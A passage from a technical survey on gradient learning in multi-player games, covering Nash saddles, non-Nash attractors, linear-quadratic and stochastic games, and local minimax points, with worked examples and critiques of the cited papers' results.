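To find when the general family allows such a joint gain, write x₂ = rx₁. The costs become

f₁ = x₁²(a/2 + br)  and  f₂ = x₁²r(c + dr/2).

Suppose b is positive. Player 1 gains if r < −a/(2b), which makes r negative. For a negative r, player 2 gains if r > −2c/d. Some value of r meets both conditions exactly when −2c/d < −a/(2b), or

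4bc > ad.

If b is negative, the same argument with the signs reversed gives the same condition.

Every Nash saddle in the family has bc > ad and so meets this condition, which means both players would leave it if they could agree on a joint move. The same is true of attracting equilibria with bc between ad/4 and ad. For example, with a = d = 1 and b = c = 0.75, the eigenvalues are 1.75 and 0.25, so gradient play returns to the origin. Yet both players would have a lower cost, −t²/4, at (t, −t) for any nonzero t.

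This derivation covers only quadratic games with two players and one variable each. Part of the conclusion extends further. Suppose J has a real negative eigenvalue λ with eigenvector v, and let vᵢ be player i's part of v. If the players move from the equilibrium by a small displacement v, player i's cost changes, to second order, by

λ|vᵢ|² − ½vᵢᵀ(∇ᵢ²fᵢ)vᵢ.

At a differential Nash equilibrium, this is negative for every player who moves. The players therefore gain together along the direction in which learning leaves the equilibrium, and this holds for any number of players.

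Both arguments leave out cost terms that a player cannot affect. Adding 3x₂² to player 1's cost in the opening example and 3x₁² to player 2's changes neither player's own slope, so J and the learning paths stay the same, and the origin is still a Nash saddle. But player 1's cost is now x₁²/2 + 2x₁x₂ + 3x₂², which is positive everywhere except at the origin, and the same holds for player 2. Moving from the origin to (t, −t) now raises each player's cost by 1.5t². The learning paths therefore don't show whether leaving the equilibrium helped or harmed the players.

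So and Ma (2025), in *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational*, deal with this by comparing only the part of each player's payoff that depends on that player's own choice. They call a mixed equilibrium uniformly stable if the eigenvalues of J stay purely imaginary however the players rescale their own gradients with positive-definite matrices. If this holds throughout a neighbourhood of the equilibrium, no small enough joint move away from it makes every player better off by that measure. Failing to reach a mixed equilibrium can then be "a blessing in disguise", as it is for the drivers, who each lose ½ on average by tossing coins and nothing by following either convention.

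### Why random starting points miss a saddle

In the opening example, gradient play converges to the origin only if x₁ = x₂ exactly at the start. That line has no area, so a starting point drawn at random from a smooth distribution lies on it with probability zero. Mazumdar and colleagues prove a general version for strict saddles, where some eigenvalues of J have negative real part, some have positive, and none have zero. The starting points from which gradient play converges to a strict saddle form a set of measure zero (zero volume). Even if the players start at random within a tiny ball around a Nash equilibrium of this kind, they converge to it with probability zero.

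The proof uses the stable manifold theorem from dynamical systems. Near a critical point, one step of gradient play multiplies small displacements by approximately the matrix I − ΓJ, where Γ is the diagonal matrix of step sizes. As an example, suppose a linear map of four variables halves the first, swaps the second and third, and doubles the fourth. A path stays near zero only if the fourth variable is exactly zero. For a nonlinear map, the theorem gives a surface W through the critical point that contains every path that stays in a small ball around the point forever. If I − ΓJ stretches at least one direction, W has fewer dimensions than the whole space and therefore zero volume.

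A path that converges to the saddle from far away must eventually enter the ball and stay there, so it reaches W after some number of steps. With small enough steps, the update is a smooth map with a smooth inverse, so the set of points that reach W after any given number of steps also has zero volume. There are countably many possible numbers of steps, and countably many balls cover all the saddles, so the set of all starting points that converge to a saddle has zero volume too.

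The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The costs are twice continuously differentiable.
- The norm of J is nowhere larger than some constant L.
- Each player uses a constant step size below 1/L.
- The strategy space is open and convex, and learning never leaves it.

In the opening example, L = 3, so the step size must be below 1/3. The bound on J excludes many ordinary costs on an unbounded space. For example, the second derivative of x⁴ grows without limit, so the theorem applies to such a cost only on a bounded region that the players do not leave.

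The theorem does not limit how long the players can stay near the equilibrium. Suppose both start near 1 in the opening example, with x₁ larger than x₂ by one millionth, and use step size 0.1. From step 20 to step 79, x₁ and x₂ are both within 0.001 of zero. Anyone who stopped the run at step 60 would conclude that learning had converged to the Nash equilibrium. But the difference between x₁ and x₂ grows by 10% at each step and passes 1 at step 145.

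If the players have only noisy estimates of their gradients, they avoid strict saddles even when they start on W, because the noise pushes them off it. For this case, Mazumdar and colleagues assume that the noise has mean zero and bounded variance, that the players' gradients do not change arbitrarily fast, and that the players stay in a bounded region. All players use the same step size, which shrinks slowly enough that the step sizes have an infinite sum but fast enough that their squares have a finite one.

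The noise must also push in every direction with some minimum strength. Mazumdar and colleagues state this condition separately for each player, but the theorem they rely on, from Pemantle (1990), requires it for every direction in the players' joint space. The difference matters if both players receive the same noise. In the opening example, such noise pushes only along the line x₁ = x₂, and players who start on that line stay on it and converge to the saddle.

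### Two-player zero-sum games have no Nash saddles

In a two-player zero-sum game, every differential Nash equilibrium attracts gradient play. Mazumdar and colleagues prove this using the fact, noted in the previous section, that the interaction terms cancel in the symmetric part S. This leaves only each player's own curvature in S, which is positive definite at a differential Nash equilibrium. Therefore Re(λ) = v*Sv is positive for every eigenvalue λ with unit eigenvector v.

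The proof also shows that, under the flow, small displacements shrink at least at the rate set by the smallest own curvature, however strong the interaction is. With finite steps, a strong interaction can require a smaller step size. For f = x²/2 + bxy − y²/2, the eigenvalues are 1 ± ib, and the players converge only if the step size is below 2/(1 + b²), which is about 0.02 when b = 10.

The result requires strictly positive curvature, which the circling game xy lacks, and exactly two players. The opening example becomes a three-player zero-sum game if we subtract x₃²/2 from player 1's cost and then give player 3 the cost −f₁ − f₂. Player 3's cost curves upward in x₃ and the other two players' slopes do not change, so the origin is still a Nash saddle.

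### Three players in a ring

The ring game mentioned earlier has a differential Nash equilibrium that is neither an attractor nor a strict saddle. To see how such a case arises, replace the coefficient 2 in that game with an adjustable k, so that player i has the cost

fᵢ = xᵢ²/2 + kxᵢxᵢ₊₁,

with player 1 following player 3. If k is positive, each player wants to be on the opposite side of zero from the next player. The eigenvalues of J are

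1 + k  and  1 − k/2 ± i(√3/2)k.

The origin is a Nash equilibrium for every k. It is attracting for k between 0 and 2 and a strict saddle for k above 2. At k = 2, the original game, the complex pair of eigenvalues is purely imaginary. The flow then brings the sum of the three numbers to zero, after which the players circle the origin at a constant distance. With finite step sizes, they slowly spiral away from it.

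The classification by Mazumdar and colleagues into attractors and saddles does not cover such pairs, because a nonzero determinant rules out only zero eigenvalues. It becomes correct if we also assume that no eigenvalue has zero real part. A small change in the costs ensures this, such as changing k from 2 to 1.99 or 2.01.

At k = 3, the eigenvalues are 4 and about −0.5 ± 2.6i, so the equilibrium repels in a spiral. Unlike in the two-by-two case, the sign of the determinant does not reveal this instability, since the determinant is 28. No joint move benefits all three players, because each player's move would need the opposite sign from the next player's, and signs cannot alternate around a ring of three.

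Without the terms xᵢ²/2, the ring corresponds to a two-action game in which each player wants to differ from the next. The even mixture is not uniformly stable, but again no joint move benefits everyone. This contradicts the claim in So and Ma's introduction that an equilibrium without uniform stability must leave room for a joint gain. Their theorem proves only that uniform stability rules out a joint gain.

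The ring also reveals an error in the avoidance theorem, which allows players to have different step sizes. The theorem defines a strict saddle by the eigenvalues of J, but learning depends on those of ΓJ. At k = 3, L is 4, so the theorem permits any step sizes below 0.25. If two players use 0.01 and the third uses 0.2, all the eigenvalues of I − ΓJ have absolute value below 1, and learning converges to the supposed saddle from every start. The theorem is correct if the step sizes are equal or if a strict saddle is defined using ΓJ. The error doesn't affect games between two players with one variable each, because the determinants of J and ΓJ have the same sign. It doesn't affect potential games either, because J is symmetric and ΓJ has as many negative eigenvalues as J.

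### Whether avoiding these equilibria is bad

Mazumdar and colleagues describe the avoidance of Nash equilibria as a fundamental problem of gradient learning, but they accept that it is not necessarily bad in potential games. If learning in such a game converges and there are no degenerate critical points, it converges with probability one to a local minimum of the potential, which is also a Nash equilibrium.

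In the opening example, φ has no minimum because it decreases without bound along (t, −t). Adding x₁⁴/4 to player 1's cost and x₂⁴/4 to player 2's creates two attracting Nash equilibria, at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), while the origin remains a Nash saddle. Each player's cost is −1.25 at either of the new equilibria and 0 at the origin, so both players benefit from avoiding the saddle.

However, a minimum of the potential is not necessarily good for the players. If we add three times the square of the other player's number to each player's cost, learning still follows the same paths to the same two equilibria. Each player's cost there is 1.75, which is higher than at the saddle.

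In other games there may be no second equilibrium to reach. One example is the ring with k = 3 and xᵢ⁴/4 added to each player's cost. At a critical point, xᵢ + xᵢ³ = −3xᵢ₊₁, so any nonzero number must have the opposite sign from the next. Signs cannot alternate around a ring of three, so the origin is the only critical point. It is also the only Nash equilibrium, because each cost is convex in its owner's variable. The quartic terms keep the players in a bounded region. Under the flow, the players keep moving forever unless they start with three equal numbers.

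Even so, every player does better on average than at the equilibrium. Along the flow, xᵢ²/2 changes at the rate −(xᵢ² + xᵢ⁴ + 3xᵢxᵢ₊₁). Since xᵢ stays bounded, this rate must average out to zero in the long run. Substituting that into the cost gives a long-run average of

−(½ × average of xᵢ² + ¾ × average of xᵢ⁴),

which is below zero, the cost at the origin. No fixed joint move benefits all three players, but as they circle they take turns at being well placed.

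This is what Bichler and colleagues call no regret, meaning that in the long run a learner does at least as well on average as it would have with the best single action in hindsight. Each player's cost would have been zero had it stayed at zero, so a learner without regret cannot have a long-run average cost above zero. But the guarantee takes the other players' behaviour as given. If each player's cost also rises steeply with the square of the next player's number, the endless cycling harms everyone. Cycling also makes the outcome hard to predict, which matters when the players are pricing algorithms in a market.

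Agents can still reach a mixed equilibrium with a different learning rule. Toonsi and Shamma (2026), in *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, give each player extra internal variables that process the payoffs of its actions over time. No player needs to know the others' payoffs. They prove that, except in a degenerate case, for any isolated equilibrium in which all players mix over all their actions, some rule of this kind converges to it from nearby starting points. The same rule still works if the payoffs change slightly.

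One of their examples is a coordination game with the same structure as the drivers' choice. In the simulation, both players start by choosing the first action with probability 0.75 and end at the even mixture. Player 2's rule extrapolates recent changes in payoffs. Player 1's rule contains an internal variable that grows without limit if its input stays constant. The extra terms in the two rules counteract each other, so the players settle.

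The stabilising rule can fail against an opponent who never changes. If player 1's first action always has a payoff of 1 and the second always has a payoff of 0, player 1 ends up choosing the second. In the driving example, this player learns to keep right against someone who always keeps left. Toonsi and Shamma prove that the standard rules they study cannot stabilise the mixture in this game without some internally unstable component. For mixed equilibria of two-player zero-sum games, stable components are enough. The two drivers would therefore need a rule with this weakness, and its only effect would be to keep them on conflicting sides half the time.

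## How often the two mismatches occur

Several papers conclude that gradient learning often settles at non-Nash points or often avoids Nash equilibria. The evidence for "often" takes four different forms:

- A mismatch can be robust, meaning that it survives small changes to the players' costs.
- Non-Nash points can make up a large share of the attractors in a collection of games. The matching figure for Nash saddles is their share of all Nash equilibria.
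- In a single game, learning can reach a non-Nash attractor from a large share of starting points.
- In a sample of randomly generated games, a large share can contain a mismatch.

These measures can differ widely. In the game f = −x²/8 − y²/2 + 0.6xy, learning reaches a non-Nash point from every start, whether such games are common or rare. Gradient play converges to a Nash saddle from almost no starting points, even if every game in a sample has one.

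### What robustness shows

Mazumdar and colleagues show that each mismatch occurs in "a continuum of games". On its own this is a weak statement, because a continuum can have zero volume in the space of all games. For example, their Nash saddles in potential games all occur where the interaction terms are equal (b = c), and such games have zero volume among all two-by-two games.

Like the non-Nash attractors discussed earlier, Nash saddles survive small changes to all the coefficients. For example, the game with a = d = 1 and b = c = 2 has a Nash saddle at the origin, which remains for any own curvatures between 0.5 and 1.5 and any interaction terms between 1.6 and 2.4, because bc is then at least 2.56 and ad at most 2.25. Mazumdar and colleagues also note that slightly biased gradient estimates do not greatly change how learning behaves near a non-degenerate Nash equilibrium, so the saddles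 are robust to small gradient errors too.

Robustness guarantees a positive probability in suitable random samples, but that probability could be one in four or one in a million.

### A count by signs

For two-by-two games, a short calculation gives actual shares. Take the earlier family

f₁ = (a/2)x₁² + bx₁x₂ and f₂ = (d/2)x₂² + cx₁x₂,

and draw the four coefficients independently from one continuous distribution that is symmetric around zero. The origin is a Nash equilibrium when a and d are both positive, which happens in a quarter of the games.

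A Nash equilibrium is a saddle of the dynamics when bc > ad. This requires b and c to have the same sign and |bc| to exceed |ad|. The first condition has probability ½, and so does the second, because |bc| and |ad| have the same distribution. So one quarter of the Nash equilibria are saddles.

A non-Nash attractor needs four things, each with probability ½:

- a and d have opposite signs.
- The positive one is larger in size, so that the trace is positive.
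- b and c have opposite signs.
- |bc| exceeds |ad|, so that the determinant is positive.

Non-Nash attractors therefore occur in 1/16 of the games. The full count is:

| | Attractor | Saddle | Source | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 3/16 | 1/16 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Not a Nash equilibrium | 1/16 | 7/16 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Total | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1 |

One quarter of the attractors are non-Nash, although only one game in sixteen has a non-Nash attractor. These fractions do not depend on the shape of the distribution, because the argument uses only signs and the comparison of two products.

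The relative strength of the interaction does matter. Suppose b and c come from a different symmetric distribution than a and d, and let q be the probability that |bc| exceeds |ad|. By the same steps, a share q/2 of the attractors are non-Nash and the same share of the Nash equilibria are saddles. Both shares are near zero when the players hardly affect each other's slopes and near one half when interaction dominates.

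The relation between b and c matters as well. In a zero-sum game, c = −b. Let a, b and d be independent standard Gaussian numbers in f = (a/2)x² + bxy − (d/2)y². Every Nash equilibrium now attracts, which accounts for a quarter of the games. A non-Nash attractor requires own curvatures of opposite sign, a positive trace and b² > |ad|. The last condition has probability of about 0.54, so non-Nash attractors occur in about 13% of the games and make up

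0.54/(1 + 0.54), or about 35%,

of all attractors. If the standard deviation of b is three times as large, the share is about 45%, and if it is a third as large, about 16%. As the interaction grows without limit, the share tends to one half.

When c = b, the game is a potential game and the result is reversed. Every attractor is a Nash equilibrium, but about 54% of Nash equilibria are saddles because they have b² > ad.

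| Gaussian coefficients | Attractors that are non-Nash | Nash equilibria that are saddles |
|---|---|---|
| b and c independent | 25% | 25% |
| c = −b (zero-sum) | 35% | none |
| c = b (potential) | none | 54% |

These figures illustrate how the shares depend on the game and are not estimates for neural networks. Changing the number of variables alone can change them greatly. Suppose ten independent games of the first type are combined into one, so that each player controls ten variables. The origin of the combined game is an attractor only if it is an attractor in all ten games. In that case, it is a Nash equilibrium with probability (3/4)¹⁰, or about 6%. So about 94% of the attractors are non-Nash, and by the same calculation about 94% of the Nash equilibria are saddles. However, only about one combined game in a million has an attractor at all.

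A real network has neither independent coefficients nor separate parts. Training is also more likely to reach a critical point that many starting points lead to, so the critical points it reaches are not a random sample.

### One game and 10,000 starting points

Daskalakis and Panageas measured this last quantity in a game that they built to contain several kinds of critical point. They combined two quadratic functions:

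g(x, y) = −x²/8 − y²/2 + 0.6xy and h(x, y) = x²/2 + y²/2 + 4xy.

The function g is the familiar example with a non-Nash attractor. The formula printed in their text swaps the roles of g and h and leaves out a shift, so that (1, 1) would not even be a critical point. Their table of results fits

f(x, y) = h(x, y)(x − 1)²(y − 1)² + g(x − 1, y − 1)x²y².

f behaves like h near (0, 0), where the second term is negligible, and like g near (1, 1), where the first term is negligible.

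At (1, 0), f is approximately ½(x − 1)² − ½y², so each player is at a strict minimum of its own cost and neither affects the other's slope. This is the game's only local Nash equilibrium. At (0, 1), each player is at a maximum of its own cost, and the point repels in every direction. At (0, 0), player 2 is at a minimum of f, which it is trying to maximize. The game Jacobian there has rows (1, 4) and (−4, −1) and purely imaginary eigenvalues ±i√15, so GDA with finite steps spirals away.

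Daskalakis and Panageas ran both GDA and optimistic GDA from 10,000 random starting points with x and y between −5 and 5. Optimistic GDA is a variant in which each player uses twice the current gradient minus the previous one.

| Outcome | GDA | Optimistic GDA |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), local Nash equilibrium | 78% | 35.4% |
| (1, 1), non-Nash | 19% | 29% |
| (0, 0), non-Nash | 0% | 25.8% |
| (0, 1) or (0.330, 0.336), non-Nash | 0% | 0% |
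| No convergence | 3% | 9.8% |

One of GDA's two attractors in this game is non-Nash, but only about a fifth of starting points lead to it. Under optimistic GDA, (0, 0) is also an attractor, and more than half of starting points lead to a non-Nash point. The frequency therefore depends on the learning rule as well as the game.

The percentages apply only to this game and this square. A different square would contain different proportions of the regions that lead to each point. The game was also designed to have a non-Nash attractor, so the experiment cannot show how common such games are.

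A second experiment used five variables per player. Daskalakis and Panageas multiplied a random cubic polynomial by the sum of the cubes of all ten variables and added Σ(xᵢ² − yᵢ²), which makes the origin a local Nash equilibrium. This time optimistic GDA did better, reaching the origin from 87% of 10,000 starting points, compared with 79.3% for GDA. The paper does not report how many of the remaining runs diverged, cycled or converged elsewhere, so the experiment does not measure how often learning reaches non-Nash points.

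### Linear-quadratic games

The main evidence from sampled games concerns linear-quadratic (LQ) games, in which several players steer one system. The state of the system is a vector z, which changes according to

z(t + 1) = Az(t) + B₁u₁(t) + B₂u₂(t).

Player i chooses the control uᵢ. Its cost is the sum of zᵀQᵢz + uᵢᵀRᵢuᵢ over all future periods, so it wants to keep the state z near zero with little effort of its own. Each player uses a linear policy uᵢ = −Kᵢz and learns the entries of Kᵢ, called gains. Gradient play in these gains is a form of multi-agent policy gradient.

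A case with a single number as the state can be worked by hand. Let z(t + 1) = 2.5z(t) + u₁(t) + u₂(t), with z(0) = 1. Without control, the state would grow without limit. If the players use gains k₁ and k₂, each period multiplies the state by α = 2.5 − k₁ − k₂. With a weight of 0.5 on the squared state and 1 on the squared control, player i's total cost is

fᵢ = (0.5 + kᵢ²)/(1 − α²),

as long as α lies between −1 and 1. Otherwise the cost is infinite.

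Wherever player i's own slope is zero, its own curvature is

2(1 − α² + 0.5 + kᵢ²)/(1 − α²)²,

which is positive. Every flat point of a player's cost is therefore a strict minimum. There can be only one, because two minima would have a maximum between them. So every critical point of this game is a global Nash equilibrium.

*Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games* (Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues, 2019) proves this for any number of players and state variables, provided that the policies stabilise the system and the states it visits span the state space. The proof fixes the policies of all players but one, which leaves the remaining player with a standard single-agent control problem. Earlier work had shown that a policy with zero gradient is optimal in that problem, even though it is not convex. LQ games of this type therefore have no non-Nash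 attractors, so experiments on them can reveal only the second mismatch, Nash equilibria that learning avoids.

The one-number example has such an equilibrium at k₁ = k₂ = 1, where the players share the work equally, α is 0.5 and each has a cost of 2. The game Jacobian there has rows (8, 80/9) and (80/9, 8). Its eigenvalues are about 16.9 and −0.89, so the equilibrium is a Nash saddle. If player 1 raises its gain slightly, player 2 can reduce its cost by lowering its own gain, which gives player 1 a reason to raise its gain further. The game has two other critical points, with gains of about 1.83 and 0.27 in either order, and both are attracting. At each of them, the player who does most of the work has a cost of about 4.57, and the other has a cost of about 0.68.

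When learning leaves the equal split in this game, it still ends at a Nash equilibrium. A Nash saddle in an LQ game therefore does not by itself show that learning finds no equilibrium.

### A thousand random systems per setting

Mazumdar and colleagues first sampled LQ games in 2018, and the 2019 paper extended the experiment. Both used two players, two state variables and one control per player, so each player learns two gains and the game Jacobian is a four-by-four matrix. The fixed matrices were

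B₁ = (1, 1)ᵀ, B₂ = (b, 1)ᵀ, Q₁ = diag(0.01, 1), Q₂ = diag(1, q), R₁ = 0.01 and R₂ = r.

When b is zero and q is small, the players' interests and abilities are badly matched. Player 2 cares mostly about the first state variable but can directly control only the second. It can influence the first only through the second, which player 1 wants to keep at zero.

For each setting of b, q and r, the researchers drew 1,000 matrices A with entries uniform between 0 and 1. In each game, they solved iteratively for a Nash equilibrium, computed the game Jacobian there by automatic differentiation and checked whether its eigenvalues had real parts of both signs.

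| What varied | What stayed fixed | Games with a Nash saddle |
|---|---|---|
| r from 0 to 1 | b = 0, q = 0.01 | at least 5%, up to about 25% near r = 0.35 |
| q from 0 to 1 | b = 0, r = 0.1 | at least 5% |
| b from −0.5 to 0.5 | q = 0.01, r = 0.1 | none found |

The last two rows are hard to reconcile. The range of b includes zero, and the setting b = 0, q = 0.01, r = 0.1 also belongs to the first row, where at least 5% of games had a Nash saddle. Because a strict saddle survives small changes, values of b close to zero should have produced dozens of cases per thousand games too. The results are consistent only if the researchers tested no values of b close to zero, and the paper does not address this.

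If the last row is right for values of b away from zero, the frequency depends strongly on the design. A count of zero in 1,000 makes a true share above about 0.3% unlikely, so changing which state variables player 2 can push would reduce the share from at least one in twenty to almost nothing.

Mazumdar and colleagues concluded in 2019 that such games may be "quite common", and they expected the problem to persist with more complicated dynamics and policies. The experiment supports the first claim for systems like those with b = 0. It does not give a rate for LQ games in general, because all the entries of A were positive and the researchers chose the other matrices by hand. The maximum of 25% is unrelated to the 25% in the count by signs, which comes from a different distribution over different games.

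The share of games with a Nash saddle also doesn't measure how often learning fails. The search found one equilibrium per game, and some of the sampled games may have had a second equilibrium that attracts, as the one-number example does. In some passages, the 2019 paper treats the equilibrium it found as the only critical point, which is correct if the equilibrium equations have a unique solution. However, the paper notes that no general conditions for uniqueness are known beyond games with a single state variable.

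### Two games that end in cycles

For two of the sampled games, the 2019 paper follows the learning itself. Both have b = 0, r = 0.01 and q = 0.147. In the first,

A has rows (0.588, 0.028) and (0.570, 0.056),

and the eigenvalues of the game Jacobian at the Nash equilibrium are

10.88, 2.02, −0.21 and −0.06.

The equilibrium attracts along two directions and repels along the other two. In the second game, A has rows (0.511, 0.064) and (0.533, 0.993), and the eigenvalues are 9.76, 0.54 and −0.01 ± 0.08i, so learning spirals outwards.

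The players started within 0.25 of the equilibrium and used a step size of 0.05. In each game they moved away and settled into a limit cycle, a closed loop they kept repeating, and different starting points led to the same loop. Smaller steps would not remove the cycle, because it comes from the continuous-time flow rather than from overshooting.

The players' average gains over time did not approach the Nash equilibrium either, and their average payoffs did not necessarily approach the equilibrium payoffs. In some simpler games, such as rock-paper-scissors under certain learning rules, the players circle an equilibrium and their average strategies converge to it, so an observer could recover the equilibrium by averaging. That method fails in these two games.

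The eigenvalues also indicate how slowly the players leave the critical point. In the first game, a small deviation in the fastest-growing direction grows by about 1% per step, so it takes about 220 steps to become ten times as large. In the second game, the same growth takes several thousand steps.

### Zero-sum LQ games

Non-Nash critical points can be ruled out in some games where the players' interests are directly opposed. In *Policy Optimization Provably Converges to Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Games*, Zhang, Yang and Başar (2019) study a game in which one player tries to lower a quadratic cost and the other tries to raise it. The cost is not convex in the first player's gains or concave in the second's, but they prove that a critical point is the Nash equilibrium if the policies stabilise the system and some technical conditions on the cost matrices hold.

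This rules out non-Nash attractors that meet the conditions. Two-player zero-sum games also have no Nash saddles, because every differential Nash equilibrium of such a game attracts gradient play.

Zhang and colleagues prove convergence from distant starting points for nested methods, in which the minimising player finds a complete best reply before each step by the maximising player. The proofs also require the maximising player's gains to stay in a set where the minimising player's problem remains well behaved, and a projection returns them to that set if necessary. The methods then converge to the equilibrium at a rate of 1/t, and exponentially fast once they are close.

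The paper provides simulations, but no proof, for simultaneous gradient steps. Simultaneous GDA still reached the equilibrium without projection in a game with three state variables that violates one of the theory's assumptions. Zhang and colleagues also report finding no LQ game in which the projection took effect during learning. These results are encouraging for zero-sum LQ games, but they do not carry over to the sampled games above, in which the players' interests are only partly opposed.

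### Noise and a fixed end date

Hambly, Xu and Yang (2023), in *Policy Gradient Methods Find the Nash Equilibrium...*, respond to the 2019 result directly. They prove that players who update simultaneously converge to the Nash equilibrium if the system has enough noise. Their games differ from the earlier ones in three ways:

- A random shock hits the state in every period.
- The game ends after a fixed number of periods.
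- Each player learns a separate set of gains for each period.

They also assume that the equilibrium is unique, which is easier to guarantee with a fixed end date.

The main theorem concerns natural policy gradient, which multiplies each player's gradient by the inverse of the state's covariance matrix. If the noise condition holds and the steps are small enough, the players' total excess cost shrinks by at least a constant factor at each step. A player's excess cost is how much more it would incur with its current policy than with its equilibrium policy, against opponents who play the equilibrium. A second theorem covers ordinary policy gradient under a stricter noise condition.

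The noise condition compares the state's smallest variance in any direction with the number of players, the length of the game, the size of the costs and the strength of the players' influence on the state. The condition is demanding, and one of the paper's examples that meets it has only two players and two periods, with no influence coefficient larger than 0.05 in magnitude. But if each player's influence shrinks in proportion to 1/N as the number of players N grows, the condition holds once N is large enough.

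In simulations, Hambly and colleagues found convergence with less noise than the theorem requires. They also ran natural policy gradient on the 2019 paper's set-up, with a fixed end date, and it converged for suitable initial policies and step sizes. They suggest that noise smooths the costs and helps the players "escape from traps".

For natural policy gradient with known system matrices, noise cannot be the explanation. A player's gradient in period t is 2EₜΣₜ, where Σₜ is the covariance matrix of the state and Eₜ depends only on the current policies, the system matrices and the cost matrices. Natural policy gradient multiplies this by the inverse of Σₜ, which leaves 2Eₜ and removes the noise. Two runs with the same initial policies and step size therefore follow the same path regardless of the amount of noise. Noise can matter for ordinary policy gradient, where Σₜ remains in the update,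 and for players who must estimate their gradients from samples.

The fixed end date has a clearer effect, as the one-number example shows. Suppose the same two players control the state for a fixed number of periods and learn separate gains for each. Let Pᵢ be the cost to player i, from the next period onwards, of a state of size 1. For the gains k₁ and k₂ of the current period,

Eᵢ = kᵢ − Pᵢ(2.5 − k₁ − k₂).

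The derivatives of E₁ and E₂ with respect to the two gains form a matrix with rows (1 + P₁, P₁) and (P₂, 1 + P₂). Its eigenvalues, 1 and 1 + P₁ + P₂, are both positive. P₁ and P₂ depend only on gains in later periods. With small enough steps, the gains in the final period therefore settle first, then those in the period before, and so on back to the start. The equilibrium attracts learning even without noise.

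If each player's cost for the final state is half the square of that state, both players' equilibrium gains for the last three decisions, starting with the final one, are 0.625, 0.962 and 0.998. In a long game, the early gains are almost exactly 1, which is the equal split that players with a single constant gain avoid. With the same system and costs, the equilibrium therefore attracts learners who can choose a different gain for each period and repels those who can't.

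This leaves open what happens in games without an end date. With one state variable, natural policy gradient divides both players' gradients by the same positive number, so the equal split remains a saddle for players with constant gains. *A Policy Iteration Algorithm for N-player General-Sum Linear Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2024) warns that natural policy gradient may fail to reach a Nash equilibrium in noiseless games unless the initial policies and step sizes are chosen carefully. It describes the general convergence of policy gradient in general-sum LQ games as "not fully understood".

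### Games with finitely many states and actions

Another standard model of multi-agent reinforcement learning is the stochastic game, in which the players' actions determine both their rewards and the next state. In the tabular version, there are finitely many states and actions, and each agent learns a separate probability for every action in every state. *Gradient play in stochastic games* (2021) proves that first-order stationary policies in this setting are the same as Nash equilibria. The first-order condition therefore guarantees here that no agent can gain by deviating alone, although in general a player can satisfy it while at a maximum of its own cost.

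As in the LQ games with general costs, only the second mismatch remains. The paper proves that this mismatch occurs in Markov potential games, a class that includes teams of agents with identical rewards. In these games, the agents' learning increases the potential. Strict Nash equilibria, where any agent that changes its policy alone does worse, are local maxima of the potential. Fully mixed equilibria, where every agent gives positive probability to every action, are saddle points. The two drivers who toss coins to choose a side of the road are a single-state example.

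These results cover whole classes of equilibria, so they hold without any sampling of games. They do not show how often mismatches occur, because that depends on how many equilibria of each type a game has. They also depend on the policy being a table of separate probabilities. When a neural network computes the probabilities, changing one weight alters the agent's behaviour in many states, and a zero gradient with respect to the weights no longer guarantees that the policy is a best reply.

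## Whether non-Nash outcomes solve a game with an order of play

About a third of the attractors in the previous section's random zero-sum games were not Nash equilibria. These are failures only if the players ought to reach a Nash equilibrium. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2020) argue in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* that a Nash equilibrium is the wrong goal in most machine-learning applications.

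Their argument starts from the way engineers pose the problems. In adversarial training, one player picks a classifier x, and the other then picks the alteration y of the inputs that does the classifier most damage. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), one player picks a generator, and the other then picks the discriminator that best tells its images from real ones. Both tasks have the form

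min over x of max over y of f(x, y),

where y may depend on x, but x may not depend on y.

The next premise is that the order of play matters. If f is convex in x and concave in y, the minimax theorem guarantees, under mild conditions on the strategy sets, that min max equals max min. The loss functions of neural networks have neither property. In the familiar example f = −x²/8 − y²/2 + 0.6xy, with x and y between −1 and 1, the two orders give different values. If player 1 moves first, its best choice is x = 0, and f ends up at 0. If player 2 moves first, its best choice is y = 0. Player 1 then goes to 1 or −1, and f ends up at −0.125.

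Nash equilibrium, however, is a concept for games in which the players choose simultaneously. Reversing the order of moves leaves the set of Nash equilibria unchanged, even though the two orders have different answers. Jin and colleagues conclude that Nash equilibrium is unsuitable for most uses of minimax problems in machine learning.

They add that even very simple functions may have no local Nash equilibrium, and give f = sin(x + y) as an example. Its slopes in x and y are both cos(x + y), which is zero when x + y is π/2 plus a multiple of π. At half of these critical points f = 1, and player 1, who wants f to be low, is at a maximum. At the others f = −1, and player 2 is at a minimum. At every critical point, therefore, one of the players would gain by moving.

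With an order of play, the same game is easy to solve because whoever moves second controls the sum x + y. The outcome is f = 1 if player 2 moves second and f = −1 if player 1 does. Gradient play with equal step sizes reaches neither outcome. The players' steps cancel, so x + y never changes, and x and y drift apart forever unless the players start at a critical point.

### Local minimax points

The full solution of the sequential game is a global minimax point (x*, y*), also called a Stackelberg equilibrium, where y* maximises f(x*, y) and x* minimises φ(x) = max over y of f(x, y). Such a point exists if f is continuous and the strategy sets are closed and bounded, but finding one is NP-hard in general. Jin and colleagues therefore define a local version.

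A point (x*, y*) is a local minimax point if there are a number δ₀ > 0 and a function h, with h(δ) → 0 as δ → 0, such that for every positive δ up to δ₀, and all x and y within δ of x* and y*,

f(x*, y) ≤ f(x*, y*) ≤ max of f(x, y′) over all y′ within h(δ) of y*.

The left-hand inequality means that player 2 cannot gain by a small move. The right-hand inequality means that if player 1 makes a small move, player 2 has a nearby reply that brings f back to at least its original value. The reply may be larger than the move, but it must shrink to zero as the move does. Every local Nash equilibrium is a local minimax point, because at such an equilibrium player 1 cannot gain by a small move even if player 2 does not reply.

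Second derivatives give a test. Let P be the matrix of second derivatives of f in x, Q the matrix in y, and R the matrix of mixed derivatives. A critical point is a local minimax point if Q is negative definite and the Schur complement

P − RQ⁻¹Rᵀ

is positive definite. Jin and colleagues call such a point strict. The formula comes from working out player 2's reply. If player 1 moves by u, the best reply is −Q⁻¹Rᵀu, and f then changes by ½uᵀ(P − RQ⁻¹Rᵀ)u to second order. P is player 1's own curvature, and the other term is the curvature that the reply adds. Since Q is negative definite, the reply can only add upward curvature.

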